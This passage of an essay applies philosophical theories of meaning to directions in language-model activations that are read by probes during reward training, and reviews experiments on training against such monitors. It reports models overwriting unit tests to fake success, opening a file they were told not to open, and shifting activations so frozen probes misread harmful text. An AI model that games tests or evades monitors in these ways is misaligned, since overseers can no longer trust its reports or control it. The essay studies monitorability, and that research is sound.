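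Artiga considers a similar worry, that theories like Millikan's find too many signals in the brain. Artiga replies that a large number is a problem only if scientists recognise far fewer, and they already attribute representations to single neurons, groups of neurons and oscillations. This reply helps with readers inside the network but not with outside probes, because neuroscientists do not count their own classifiers among the brain's receivers.

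A better reply is that a state has content only for readers with a function that the state serves. How much this excludes depends on how strict the limit is. A lenient version requires only that the reader has a function and that accurate states help it perform that function. This rules out very little that anyone would want to build. The reward readout qualifies, but so does a probe that a student fits for one graph. A lookout in a fire tower also qualifies, because the lookout's job depends on smoke, so smoke would represent fire.

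A strict version also requires the producer to have the function of helping that particular reader. Artiga includes this requirement in the definition of a representation. It rules out the smoke and the student's probe, but also the bat and most reward readouts, since a penalty doesn't train the network to help the readout score accurately.

A compromise would count a reader only if it uses the state for its own task and helps explain why the producer keeps making that state. This excludes the lookout and the student, because the smoke and the activations would be the same without them. It includes the bat. It also includes a reward readout together with the training algorithm that acts on its score, if they read the network being trained and not a frozen copy.

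The compromise probably gives the separate-meaning view its best chance, but it treats identical probes differently. If one probe supplied rewards and an identical one read the same direction only to monitor the network, only the first would give the direction a meaning. Historical theories of meaning accept such differences between identical things, as the case of Swampman shows. It is also hard to find a reason for the compromise other than to count reward readouts as readers without counting every probe.

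Cao's position would exclude more readers, because she requires a receiver to be able to act in the world in ways that affect its own outcomes. She therefore doubts that groups of neurons deep in the brain qualify, and attributes representations to the whole cognitive system. A readout that returns a number would fail this test, and a block of later layers might fail it too. If both fail, neither reader gives the direction a meaning.

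### What an engineer gains from two contents

An engineer usually wants to predict one thing, such as what the network will write if she pushes an activation along the direction. She can predict this from what the direction means to the later layers. If she pushes the activation for a sentence about the painter back towards the values typical of famous people, the network writes the same claim in more confident wording, without "reportedly". If she had labelled the direction "false claim" because a probe could read falsehood from it, she might have expected the claim to become more accurate.

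The readout's content helps predict where the reward will go wrong. Suppose the network writes 100 sentences, and the readout penalises every sentence about an obscure person and no others.

| Subject | True sentences | False sentences | Readout's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 72 | 8 | No penalty |
| Obscure | 8 | 12 | Penalty |

The readout is right about 84 of the 100 sentences, but the network could avoid the penalty entirely by writing only about well-known people. The share of false sentences would then fall from 20% to 10% without the network becoming more accurate about any subject. An engineer who compares the two contents would know to check true sentences about obscure people and false ones about famous people, since those are the 16 sentences the readout gets wrong.

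A critic can reply that none of this requires the direction to have two meanings. The engineer needs to know what the later layers do with the activation and how often the readout's score agrees with the facts. The score can be true or false, because researchers designed it to indicate false claims, while the direction can mean only "obscure subject". This reply is strong when the readout is an outside device that researchers will later remove. It is weaker when the readout and the network work together after training, as when probes flagged Gemma's doubtful claims for it to reconsider. Both readers then contribute to the system's answer, so describing the direction by only one of them would leave some of the system's behaviour unexplained.

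Separate meanings also make some ordinary questions ambiguous. If someone asks whether a network represents a request as harmful, the answer may be yes for the later layers and no for the readout. Usually the question is about what the network will do, so the meaning for the later layers is what matters. In those cases, the separate-meaning view gives the same answer as the view that later layers fix the meaning. The two views then differ only over whether the meaning for the readout also counts as content of the network's state.

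### Four stages of the shifted state

If the readout counts as a reader and its job is still to find harmful text, then on the separate-meaning view we can say whether the direction means "harmful text" at each stage of the shifted-state example.

| Stage | Position of harmful text | Meaning for later layers | Meaning for readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | +1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| After the shift, before the correction | −1 | Harmless | Harmless |
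| After the correction | −1 | Harmful | Harmless |
| After refitting the readout | −1 | Harmful | Harmful |

The state is correct for both the later layers and the frozen readout at the start, and wrong for both just after the shift. Once the later layers correct for the shift, the state is correct for them but still wrong for the readout, and neither reading takes priority over the other. From a low penalty at that stage, researchers can conclude only that harmful text has reached a position that means "harmless" to the readout.

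## The case that conflict leaves the meaning unsettled

That conclusion assumes that a position along the direction can have a meaning for a readout even while the network is being trained to mislead it. Millikan's theory rules this out, because it requires a producer and a consumer that have adapted to cooperate. If she is right, a conflict between the network and the readout removes meaning from the position instead of giving it a separate meaning for each reader.

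### The cooperation condition

Artiga explains in *Signaling without Cooperation* why producer and consumer must have evolved to depend on each other. Producers would stop signalling if they gained nothing from the response, and consumers would start ignoring the signal if they gained nothing from it.

Partial common interest is enough for a signal to carry meaning. Some biologists think that a gazelle's high jumps show a predator that the gazelle has spotted it, or that the gazelle is too fit to catch. Both animals then avoid a pointless chase, even though their other interests mostly conflict.

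When a text is harmless, a low score is correct and the network receives no penalty, so the network and the readout might seem to share an interest of this kind. But a low score for a harmful text benefits the network just as much, so the readout's accuracy can't explain why training kept the producer's settings. Millikan's condition therefore implies that the position here is not a signal to the readout at all.

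Even before reward training, the direction was not a signal to the readout, because researchers fitted the readout to a finished network that had never adapted to help it. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) describe a related approach, in which a signal's content depends on how the actions it guides can stabilise the signalling. A penalty for being read correctly destabilises the signalling.

The producer and the later layers, by contrast, were trained together to predict text. Where the later layers use the direction, it can keep its content for them even if it has none for the readout. So conflict with the readout leaves the meaning unsettled only if the penalty also disrupts cooperation between the producer and the later layers.

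### Deceptive fireflies

Females of the firefly *Photuris versicolor* hunt males of other firefly species. When such a male flashes, the female answers with the flash that a willing female of his own species would give, and eats him when he arrives. Stegmann argues that on Millikan's theory her flash has no content, because hunter and prey have no common interest here. The flash therefore can't be false, even though it is natural to describe it as falsely announcing a mate.

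In *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009), Stegmann concludes that many animal signals lack the cooperation Millikan requires and that consumers alone give signals their content. In *The Content of Animal Signals* (2018), he proposes that a signal means *X* if it produces a response that the receiver acquired because of past signals of the same kind that occurred together with *X*. Male fireflies approach the flash because such flashes came from willing females in their ancestors' time, so the flash means "willing female", whoever makes it.

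On this formula, a misled readout receives a false signal. The readout gives low scores at −1 because researchers fitted it to examples where harmless text lay there. When training moves harmful text to −1, that position still means "harmless" to the readout, so the designers can say that the network's state is literally false.

Stegmann's formula, like the lenient version of the separate-meaning view, makes content very common. In one of Artiga's examples, male wolf spiders court by waving and tapping their forelegs, and jumping spiders use this display to find prey. If only a jumping spider is watching, the formula implies that the display means "food", while on Millikan's theory it still means "male willing to mate". Artiga also considers a version in which a signal always has a content for every potential receiver. On that version, a direction would still mean something to a readout that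 researchers had disconnected, whereas it would not if content required a receiver that is present.

Stegmann admits that it can be hard to tell which conditions present during learning count. In the painter's case, the examples far along the direction were mostly false claims, and mostly claims about obscure people. They were also claims a grader had marked as false. The readout learned from those marks, so "claim that this grader would reject" fits the formula about as well as "false claim".

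### Errors without a false signal

Artiga thinks that Millikan can keep her condition despite the firefly case. One option is to accept that the hunter's flash means nothing and that the male firefly mistakes it for a signal. Male bees make a similar mistake when newly hatched blister beetles gather in a cluster that looks and smells like a female bee. The males try to mate with the cluster, and the larvae climb onto them and end up in a nest. We can explain the firefly's mistake without supposing that the flash is a signal, just as we can explain the bee's without supposing that the cluster is a bee.

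The same reply works well for readouts. When a frozen readout scores harmful text as harmless, the score is false, but the examples researchers used to fit it explain the error without implying that the network represented the text as harmless.

Artiga's other option is that the hunter's flash inherits its meaning from the flash it imitates. Evolution keeps the imitation close, so if the females of the prey species began to flash more brightly, the hunters would probably follow. The two flashes could therefore belong to one biological kind with one content. In the version Artiga calls the most revisionary, the mechanisms that produce the flashes also belong to one kind. Either way, the hunters don't change what the flash means, because the signalling system has lasted despite them and only the honest females help to explain why it exists.

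The firefly comparison is harder to apply to the shifted state. Honest female fireflies still flash, but once harmless text has moved to −3, there is no honest signal left at −1 to imitate. Training also keeps the network's new settings partly because harmful text gets low scores, whereas the hunters do nothing to sustain the fireflies' signalling system. Inherited content is more plausible when evasion is rare, for example if a few harmful texts drift to −1 while harmless text stays there and the later layers still rely on that position.

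### Persisting because of a penalty or despite it

Distinguishing between lasting because of something and lasting despite it helps show when reward training changes a function. Suppose again that training adds a readout's penalty to a loss on the network's output. The table gives invented figures for two arrangements of weights, comparing each with the same network without that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Change in output loss | Change in penalty | Total |
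|---|---|---|---|
| Separates harmful from harmless text for the later layers | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Blurs that separation and so lowers the score | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Training would favour either arrangement. If the direction still separates the texts, that arrangement persists despite the penalty because the later layers use it, so positions along the direction keep their content. An arrangement that blurs the separation persists because it scores low, not because it informs the later layers, though they may keep using what is left of the signal for a while. If reward training continues long enough, the direction's old function of informing them has no recent successes to support it.

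### What the producer responds to

A theory can avoid much of this conflict by basing a state's meaning on its producer instead of its readers. Neander (2013), in *Toward an Informational Teleosemantics*, argues that a system can have the function of responding to a particular cause. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of responding to dimming light by secreting melatonin, which makes people sleepy. A gland that secreted it at random would be less useful. On her view, a sensory state represents the cause that its producer has the function of responding to.

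The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between Millikan's and Neander's theories with a frog that snaps at flies. Millikan looks at what the frog's prey-catching system needs, so the frog's state means "frog food". On Neander's theory, the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system can't detect whether an object is nutritious and so can't have been selected to do so.

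In the painter's case, the activation lies far along the direction whether a sentence about an obscure person is true or false. The layers that produce it respond to obscurity and don't respond separately to falsehood. Neander proposed her theory only for sensory representations, but if it extends to language models, the direction means "obscure subject" no matter how many readouts use it as a sign of falsehood. The content could also be narrower, such as "rare name". On her theory, the direction means the more distant cause, the obscure person, only if the model was selected for responding to the nearer cause, the rare name, as a means of responding to the person. It is unclear whether training on text selects for detecting obscure people in this way or only for detecting how people write about them.

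On Neander's view, the direction's content stays the same only as long as the function of the earlier layers that produce it does. If reward training only teaches the later layers to withdraw claims about obscure people, the content changes on a consumer-based view but not on hers. It changes on her view if the earlier layers come to respond to something else, such as claims the network has little evidence for, and training preserves them because they respond to it. Passing a loss back through the readout adjusts the earlier layers directly, so it is more likely to change their function than training that mainly adjusts the later layers.

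Millikan objects that producers are selected for making true representations, however they arrive at them. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, report her example of someone who concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and happens to be right. The belief serves its consumers as well as a properly formed one would. Likewise, if a misspelling makes a name look rare and the person really is obscure, the later layers still produce suitably hedged output. But lucky cases can't keep the output loss low over millions of texts. The producer needs a reliable way of responding to do that, which makes Neander's response functions plausible for trained networks even if Millikan is right about single cases.

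Withrington combines the two approaches in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*. A signal represents a condition only if that condition makes the receiver's response beneficial and is one of the signal's normal causes. Obscurity meets both requirements in the painter's case, since it causes the activation and makes hedging worthwhile. Falsehood matters to the readout but doesn't cause the activation, so it is not part of the content.

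### Shea's input condition

Shea (2007), in *Consumers Need Information*, keeps the consumer's role in defining content but adds a condition on the input. He worries about circularity. If a state's content is defined as whatever made its consumer succeed, saying that an animal succeeded because its state was true explains very little, just as it explains very little to say that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

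Shea therefore requires the state to carry correlational information, which Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets out as follows. A state *R* carries information about a condition *C* if

$$\text{chance}(C \mid R) > \text{chance}(C \mid \text{not } R)$$

within some region of space and time, and the difference has a common natural reason. That information must also help to explain why the system exists. Shea keeps the requirements that the producer and consumer cooperate and that *C* explain the consumer's success. Artiga replies that the older theory can answer the charge of circularity, and that if it can't, Shea's probably can't either.

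Shea needs his other requirements to choose between the painter's two readers, because the information requirement alone isn't enough. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, 12 of the 20 about obscure people (60%) were false, compared with 10% of those about well-known people. The direction therefore carries information about both obscurity and falsehood.

Successful reward training could remove the direction's information about falsehood. If the network learned to write about obscure people so carefully that only 2 of the 20 sentences were false, a sentence in either group would have a 10% chance of being false. The direction would still mark obscurity, but the readout would penalise sentences that were no more likely than others to be false.

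In her reply, Millikan says that we can explain why true representations lead to success without appealing to natural information. She also thinks that simple representational systems depend on what she calls locally recurrent natural information, not on Shea's correlational kind. As Shea (2008) explains it, a correlation is useful in this sense when the reason for it carries over from past cases to new ones. A mother's face looks much the same from year to year, so a child can keep recognising her by it. The information holds only where the reason for the correlation does, and the user needs some way, however rough, of staying within those limits.

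Artiga's paper gives an example of such limits. A bird species' alarm calls accompany cats in the city but more often accompany sparrowhawks in the country. A frozen readout is like a listener who learned the calls in the city and then moved to the country.

### No content, indeterminate content and old content

Philosophers usually discuss indeterminate content in cases with only one reader. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature called Democritus that eats anything orange and round, which is usually a peach. Suppose it eats 100 such things. Each of the 90 peaches adds a benefit of 1, and each of the other 10 items reduces the total by 0.5, so the total benefit is 85. If the creature's mechanism is a peach detector, it has been right 90 times and wrong 10 times. If it is a detector of orange round things, it has been right every time, with an average benefit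 of 0.85. The total is the same either way, so the benefit alone can't show which of the two the mechanism was selected to detect.

Martínez argues that Millikan's theory doesn't escape this problem. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks Millikan's focus on the consumer rules out some candidates, such as the pattern of light on an animal's eye, but leaves several properties of the same object. He also rejects the idea that the state means all of them at once, because neither scientists nor ordinary people would say it means that. In the painter's case, "obscure person" and "person whom writers hedge about" could be equally good descriptions of what the later layers need, even if no one had built a readout.

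The two readers can make the content indeterminate only if both qualify as consumers. Suppose training had rewarded the producer for helping the later layers hedge about obscure people and for helping a readout identify false claims. Both conditions, obscurity and falsity, would then help explain why the direction exists. Someone who rejects separate contents for separate readers could say that the content is indeterminate between the two conditions. Bergman argues that indeterminacy may be a real feature of some representations, and compares it to vagueness to show that accepting it would not be catastrophic. Many words have borderline cases but still clearly apply in other cases. Likewise, a position far along the direction would be correct for a false claim about an obscure person, because both conditions hold. For a true claim about an obscure person, only one condition holds, so there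 would be no fact about whether that position was correct.

On Millikan's theory, a direction has no content if only a reward readout uses it and training penalises high scores, so the network can't misrepresent anything along it. But a direction keeps the content it had earlier if training has changed where texts lie along it and has not yet given the producer a new function. The network can still get that earlier content wrong.

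How long old content lasts depends on the theory of function. Some philosophers count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flying. A deployed network raises a further problem because selection has stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one proposal for such cases, that a trait keeps its function as long as it stays useful. On that proposal, a direction that the later layers still use after deployment would keep its function, but it would lose any function it had only for a disconnected readout.

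### What −1 means in the shifted state

Assume that the later layers used the direction before reward training began, and that harmful text has now moved from +1 to −1 and harmless text to −3. The table gives the meaning of −1 on each view.

| View | Before the later layers correct for the shift | After training has preserved the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | "Harmless" for the later layers; nothing for the readout | "Harmful" for the later layers; nothing for the readout |
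| Stegmann | "Harmless" for both | "Harmful" for the later layers; "harmless" for the frozen readout |
| Neander | "Harmless" | "Harmful", once training has also preserved the producer's new response |
| Shea | No content | "Harmful" for the later layers; nothing for the frozen readout |

Wherever the table says "harmless", the state is false, because the text at −1 is harmful. Shea's theory gives no content before the correction because the later layers need −1 to go with harmless text, and it now goes with harmful text. (This treats his conditions as necessary, although Artiga presents them only as sufficient, and it counts correlations only in the network as it now is.)

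On Neander's view, whether the meaning has changed depends on whether training now favours the producer's new response. The penalty lowered the values for harmful and harmless text alike, regardless of content, so it did not select for responding to harm. The correction does. If an update undid the shift but left the correction in place, harmless text would return to −1, the later layers would add 2, and the network would treat it as harmful. The output loss would rise, so training now favours keeping harmful text at −1 and harmless text at −3.

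Refitting the readout changes the conclusion only on Stegmann's account. The refitted readout responds differently, so −1 comes to mean "harmful" for it too, but helping the readout still doesn't benefit the network.

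## What reward training does to the direction in language models

The shifted state is an invented example. The theories conflict over it because the readout and the later layers have come to treat the same position differently. This conflict matters in practice only if reward training can produce something similar in a real network. Researchers have trained language models against readouts in each of the four arrangements described earlier. In some of these experiments, the readout and the later layers did come to treat the same position differently, mostly when training backpropagated the loss through the readout.

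After training, researchers can check how the network behaves, whether the original readout still separates the two kinds of text, and whether a fresh probe, fitted to the trained network's activations, can separate them. If the fresh probe succeeds where the original readout fails, the information has survived along a different direction or with a different cut-off. AUROC helps to distinguish a changed direction from a changed cut-off because it stays the same when every text moves by the same amount, as in the shifted state.

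### A frozen readout

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, reports a shift very like the invented one. The researchers trained two models that already complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed. With a frozen readout, the loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. This happened because activations on harmful and harmless text had both moved down along the readout's direction, until those on harmful text lay on the harmless side of the cut-off. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five updates shows the two groups moving together but staying apart from each other.

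The plot does not show whether the later layers corrected for the move, as they do in the invented example. The harmful replies would have continued if the later layers had corrected for it, but also if they had never used the direction. The second explanation is plausible for the models chosen, since a network that complies with every request has less need to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the later layers did not use the direction, the move required no correction, and on a consumer-based view the direction had no content for those layers before or after training.

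The change was probably more than a uniform shift. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reran the harmfulness experiment and tested the original readout on 1,000 labelled answers. Its AUROC was 0.87 before training and fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they froze the readout used in training or refitted it. A uniform shift would have left the AUROC unchanged. Newly trained linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so most of the information had survived but no longer lay along the original readout's direction.

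Both accounts can be right. The plot covers only the first five updates, so training may have begun with a shift and later rearranged the activations. The plot's other axis shows a second source of variation, so points can look well separated without being well separated along the readout's direction.

Longer training produced a more extreme change. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original readout's AUROC was 0.30, so harmful answers scored lower than harmless ones in 70% of pairs. If the original readout still determined the direction's meaning, a higher position would still mean "more harmful", and the network would rank most pairs wrongly. Researchers could repair the readout in the shifted state by moving its cut-off, but no cut-off would help here. They would have to fit a new direction or reverse the old one.

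### A refitted readout

In the rerun by Fel and colleagues, refitting the readout after each update reduced the harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama. The selected networks kept at least 95% of their original performance on general benchmarks.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* also tried this on honesty, with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. The test pressures the model to say something false and checks whether its answer contradicts what it says it believes without pressure. The original model scored 0.47. Training against a single linear probe at each layer raised the score to 0.63. Training against groups of probes, any one of which could flag a text as dishonest, raised it to 0.70 with non-linear probes and 0.75 with linear ones.

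Fresh linear probes could still detect harmfulness in the networks trained against refitted linear readouts, with an AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The networks also wrote fewer harmful replies. Training did not produce the outcome Nanda fears, in which no simple probe can read the network, but the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 updates and the honesty runs 30. Some of the later layers did become harder to read in a version that discarded the old readout and fitted a new one from scratch after every update.

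For honesty, the evidence that dishonesty remained readable comes largely from a different kind of text than the evidence that behaviour improved. Fresh probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of the kind used to fit them, in which models had been told to lie or to be honest. On the pressure test that showed the improvement in behaviour, a probe scored only 0.73 on the original network and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

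The replies also make it unclear what the readout was detecting. The networks trained against refitted harmfulness readouts explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. Many other replies were garbled, offered nothing usable, or turned the request into something harmless. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

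In a similar reply, a dessert recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The position at that word is false if the fresh direction means "harmful reply", because the recipe is harmless, but correct if the direction means "the kind of word that harmful replies contain". The training data fits both readings, because every word of a harmful reply was labeled "harmful". As in the painter's case, the researchers' label for the direction does not show which property it tracks.

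### How much a rotation matters

The readouts turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions as they were refitted to the changing network. Probes fitted to an unchanged network can differ by nearly as much, so the rotation alone does not show a complete change in how the network represents harm. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same model, each on a different set of 500 replies. The average cosine between their directions was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Activations have so many dimensions that many different directions can separate the same two kinds of text. The refitted harmfulness readouts used the same labelled texts every time, so differences between samples cannot explain their rotation. Some of it may still reflect a choice among directions that would have worked about equally well.

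The difference between the average activations on two kinds of text depends less on such choices. Fel and colleagues found that this difference turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 degrees on Llama when the loss passed through a readout. But on Mistral it also turned by about 50 degrees when the score came from a frozen copy, and the original readout still had an AUROC of 0.84 in that case.

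A direction can turn this far without harming the readout because the readout measures only differences along its own direction. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and harmful and harmless text initially differ by (2, 0) on average. The readout uses only the first number. Training then adds an average difference of 2.4 in the second number, so the total becomes (2, 2.4), which points about 50 degrees away from (2, 0). Harmful text still scores 2 higher on the readout than harmless text, on average. If the spread of the first number also stays the same, the readout works as well as before.

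A change in angle alone is weak evidence that a direction's meaning has changed. On a consumer-based view, the change matters if it alters how some reader responds or the condition under which that response succeeds. A new difference in the second number might greatly affect the later layers without affecting the readout.

### Scores as preference labels

In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz tried both of their uses of a readout on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training. The readout supplied preference labels in one use and was part of the loss in the other. They also trained a version in which an ordinary text classifier chose the preferred replies.

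The table gives the results for preference training. A held-out probe is one fitted before training and not used to label any replies. The original model gave toxic replies to 23% of test prompts.

| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

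Probes continued to work better when the model was trained on labels from probes than when the labels came from the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. But the training loss uses only the probabilities of the two replies, whether a probe or the classifier labelled them, so it doesn't directly reward readable activations.

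A more indirect possibility is that the later layers learn to respond to the direction that the probe reads. This may be an easy way to learn the probe's labels, because they depend on the model's own activations. The later layers would then use the direction to avoid toxic wording, and its content for them would become close to its content for the probe. Steering along the direction before and after training could test this, because the effect on toxicity should be larger afterwards.

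The evidence for any effect is thin, however. Wehner and Fritz trained each version once and warn that their measurements were noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The text classifier that chose the preferred replies for one version also measured the final toxicity, which gave that version an advantage. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama on preferences from an automatic judge of harmfulness that reads only the text. The original readout kept an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87, almost the same as before training, so labels from a text classifier do not generally make activations harder to read. The two experiments also tested probes on different text. Wehner and Fritz used activations from replies that the trained model wrote, while Fel and colleagues ran the trained models on a fixed set of answers. Once a model writes fewer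 and milder toxic replies, those that remain may be harder to tell from the rest.

Adding the readout's score to the loss as a penalty had little effect on behaviour. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised the rate of toxic replies to 38%, and the rate was 35% with the penalty. The readouts used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 with one readout and 0.958 with ten, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic text and left their order mostly unchanged. That would be a mild form of the shifted state, produced by a much weaker penalty than in the harmfulness experiments.

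### Scores as numbers in the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, put a readout's score into the reward without passing a gradient through it. They gave two small models programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that checked their solutions. A program that ran earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The models learned to replace the tests with a line that printed a success message. After ordinary reward training, Phi-4-mini cheated this way on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

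To find a direction for this behaviour, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker paid by the number of support tickets closed either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the activations on the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut" direction. They then reduced the reward $r$ of any reply whose position along it was above average:

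$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Wu and Tang also tried subtracting $\alpha z$ from the reward, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the reply's score exceeds its group's average and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the calculated rewards for a cheating reply with $z = 1$ and a failed honest attempt with a below-average score, alongside the cheating rates they measured in Phi-4-mini.

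| Penalty | Reward for cheating | Reward for a failed honest attempt | Measured rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplication, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Multiplication, α = 2 | −1.62 | 0.5 | 24.9% |

At a strength of 2, what Wu and Tang call a discount makes the reward negative for every reply with an above-average score, because $\sigma(z)$ is then greater than one half. Cheating then earns a lower reward than an honest failure, which probably explains why cheating fell so sharply between strengths of 1 and 2. On Llama, the same penalty reduced cheating from 78.9% to 15.1%.

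It is less clear what the readout measured. Wu and Tang describe taking the score from the activation on the last token of the prompt. The model computes that activation before it writes anything, so it is the same for every reply to the same prompt. If each group contained only replies to one prompt, $z$ would always be zero and the penalty would have no effect. So either the score came from somewhere in the reply, or the groups mixed several prompts. In the second case, the score would measure how much a problem encourages cheating, not whether a particular reply cheats, and it would be wrong to describe the direction as "this reply takes a shortcut".

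Wu and Tang also report that reward training left the direction almost unchanged. When they extracted it again from trained models, its cosine with the original was at least 0.99, so it had turned by no more than about 8 degrees. But they checked only two models, one that could overwrite the tests and one that could not, and neither was trained with the shortcut score in its reward. The result therefore does not show what happens to a direction when the reward depends on it. The result also concerns how the models process general sentences about shortcuts, not how they write code.

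*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary run in which networks trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as the networks they started from, and a safety direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999. The paper sets these results aside because a network that has barely changed cannot test whether a probe survives change. Wu and Tang's models, by contrast, changed a great deal in behaviour, so their result may mean that a model can learn to cheat almost every time with little change to this direction.

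Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target, but the prompt gave only a range that included the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was told not to open. With ordinary rewards, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a readout's score from the reward almost eliminated this behavior, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

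The score worked about equally well with and without a gradient through the readout, but the readout lost much more accuracy with the gradient. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, started at 0.98. It was still between 0.87 and 0.90 late in training without the gradient, but fell to 0.57 by update 150 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Fresh probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three runs. The readout's accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, so a simple shift could account for much of the fall.

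The harmfulness experiments do not have that problem because they used AUROC. The table gives the results for Mistral, from one run of each kind. In the last two rows, the readout's direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless answers.

| Training | Harmfulness score | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
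| Preferences from a judge that reads the text | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Loss passed back through a refitted readout | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Score on the network's own activations, used as a number | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Score on a frozen copy, used as a number | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The rows differ in more than the gradient, so Fel and colleagues also isolated its effect. They began with a loss that reached the network only through the probabilities of its words, then added a penalty from a frozen readout on the network's activations. On Mistral, the original readout's AUROC was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.74. In these runs, the activation term of the gradient caused most of the drop in AUROC. A readout that supplies only a number reads the same activations and affects behaviour at least as much, but the direction keeps most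 of its old relation to harm.

This matters for the view that the readout fixes the direction's meaning by shaping the network. The original readout becomes least accurate in the arrangement that changes the direction most. When the score is only a number, the readout stays accurate, but mainly because training leaves the direction unchanged. The reward then shapes what the network writes much more than what the direction indicates.

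### Scores from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues took their reward from a frozen copy of Gemma, and hallucinations fell by 58%. Of that fall, 10 points came from the trained model's own greater accuracy. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into a reply while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the reply more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the gain did not depend on reward training, since inserting the untrained model's corrections improved the rest of its replies by 24.9 points.

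The trained network's replies contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its word probabilities had also changed 10% to 20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, although the difference varied considerably between runs.

The evidence that the reward readouts worked as well on the trained network as on the frozen copy comes from only one run, which used the readouts to pick the best of 32 possible corrections. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so if training had moved all 32 by the same amount, the test would not have detected it.

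Prasad and colleagues conclude in their article about the work that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but their experiment does not quite test that. The score came from a frozen copy, so training had no direct incentive to change the representation, however easy that would have been. The result shows that learning to write better corrections was easier than finding wording that misled the copy, though they note in the paper that this could change with more training.

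Fel and colleagues found that the direction did change in their harmfulness experiments. When they continued training the networks on a score from a frozen copy, the networks began to write long moralising passages or repeat refusals, which scored as very harmless. The original readout was still fairly accurate, but the text had become useless. Because training could not exploit the gap between the score and what the designers wanted through the activations, it did so through the output.

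In this arrangement, the later layers and the reward function read different networks, so they have little opportunity to change the same direction in conflicting ways. The direction in the trained network may still drift. On Mistral it turned 50 degrees even though no readout scored that network's activations during training, so drift is not by itself evidence that a reward readout caused it.

Prasad and colleagues also compared their readouts with Gemma's written judgement. They had the untrained model write 256 possible corrections for each hallucination. They then picked the best one using either the readouts or Gemma's ratings of each correction from 1 to 10. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the readouts. Gemma's activations therefore held information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings did not fully reflect.

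This is some evidence that the later layers do not use information that a readout can detect. But the comparison favoured the readouts, which had been trained on thousands of verdicts by a stronger model, while Gemma had only an instruction. The article suggests several reasons why a model might not use this information. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may be poorly connected to the part that writes the claim. Only the last reason would mean that the later layers cannot use the direction. In the other cases, they might use it for some requests and not others.

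### Whether later layers use what survives

Fresh probes recovered the trained concept in nearly all of these experiments. A probe shows only that the information is there, not that a later layer responds to it, so these results don't establish that the direction has moved and kept its meaning.

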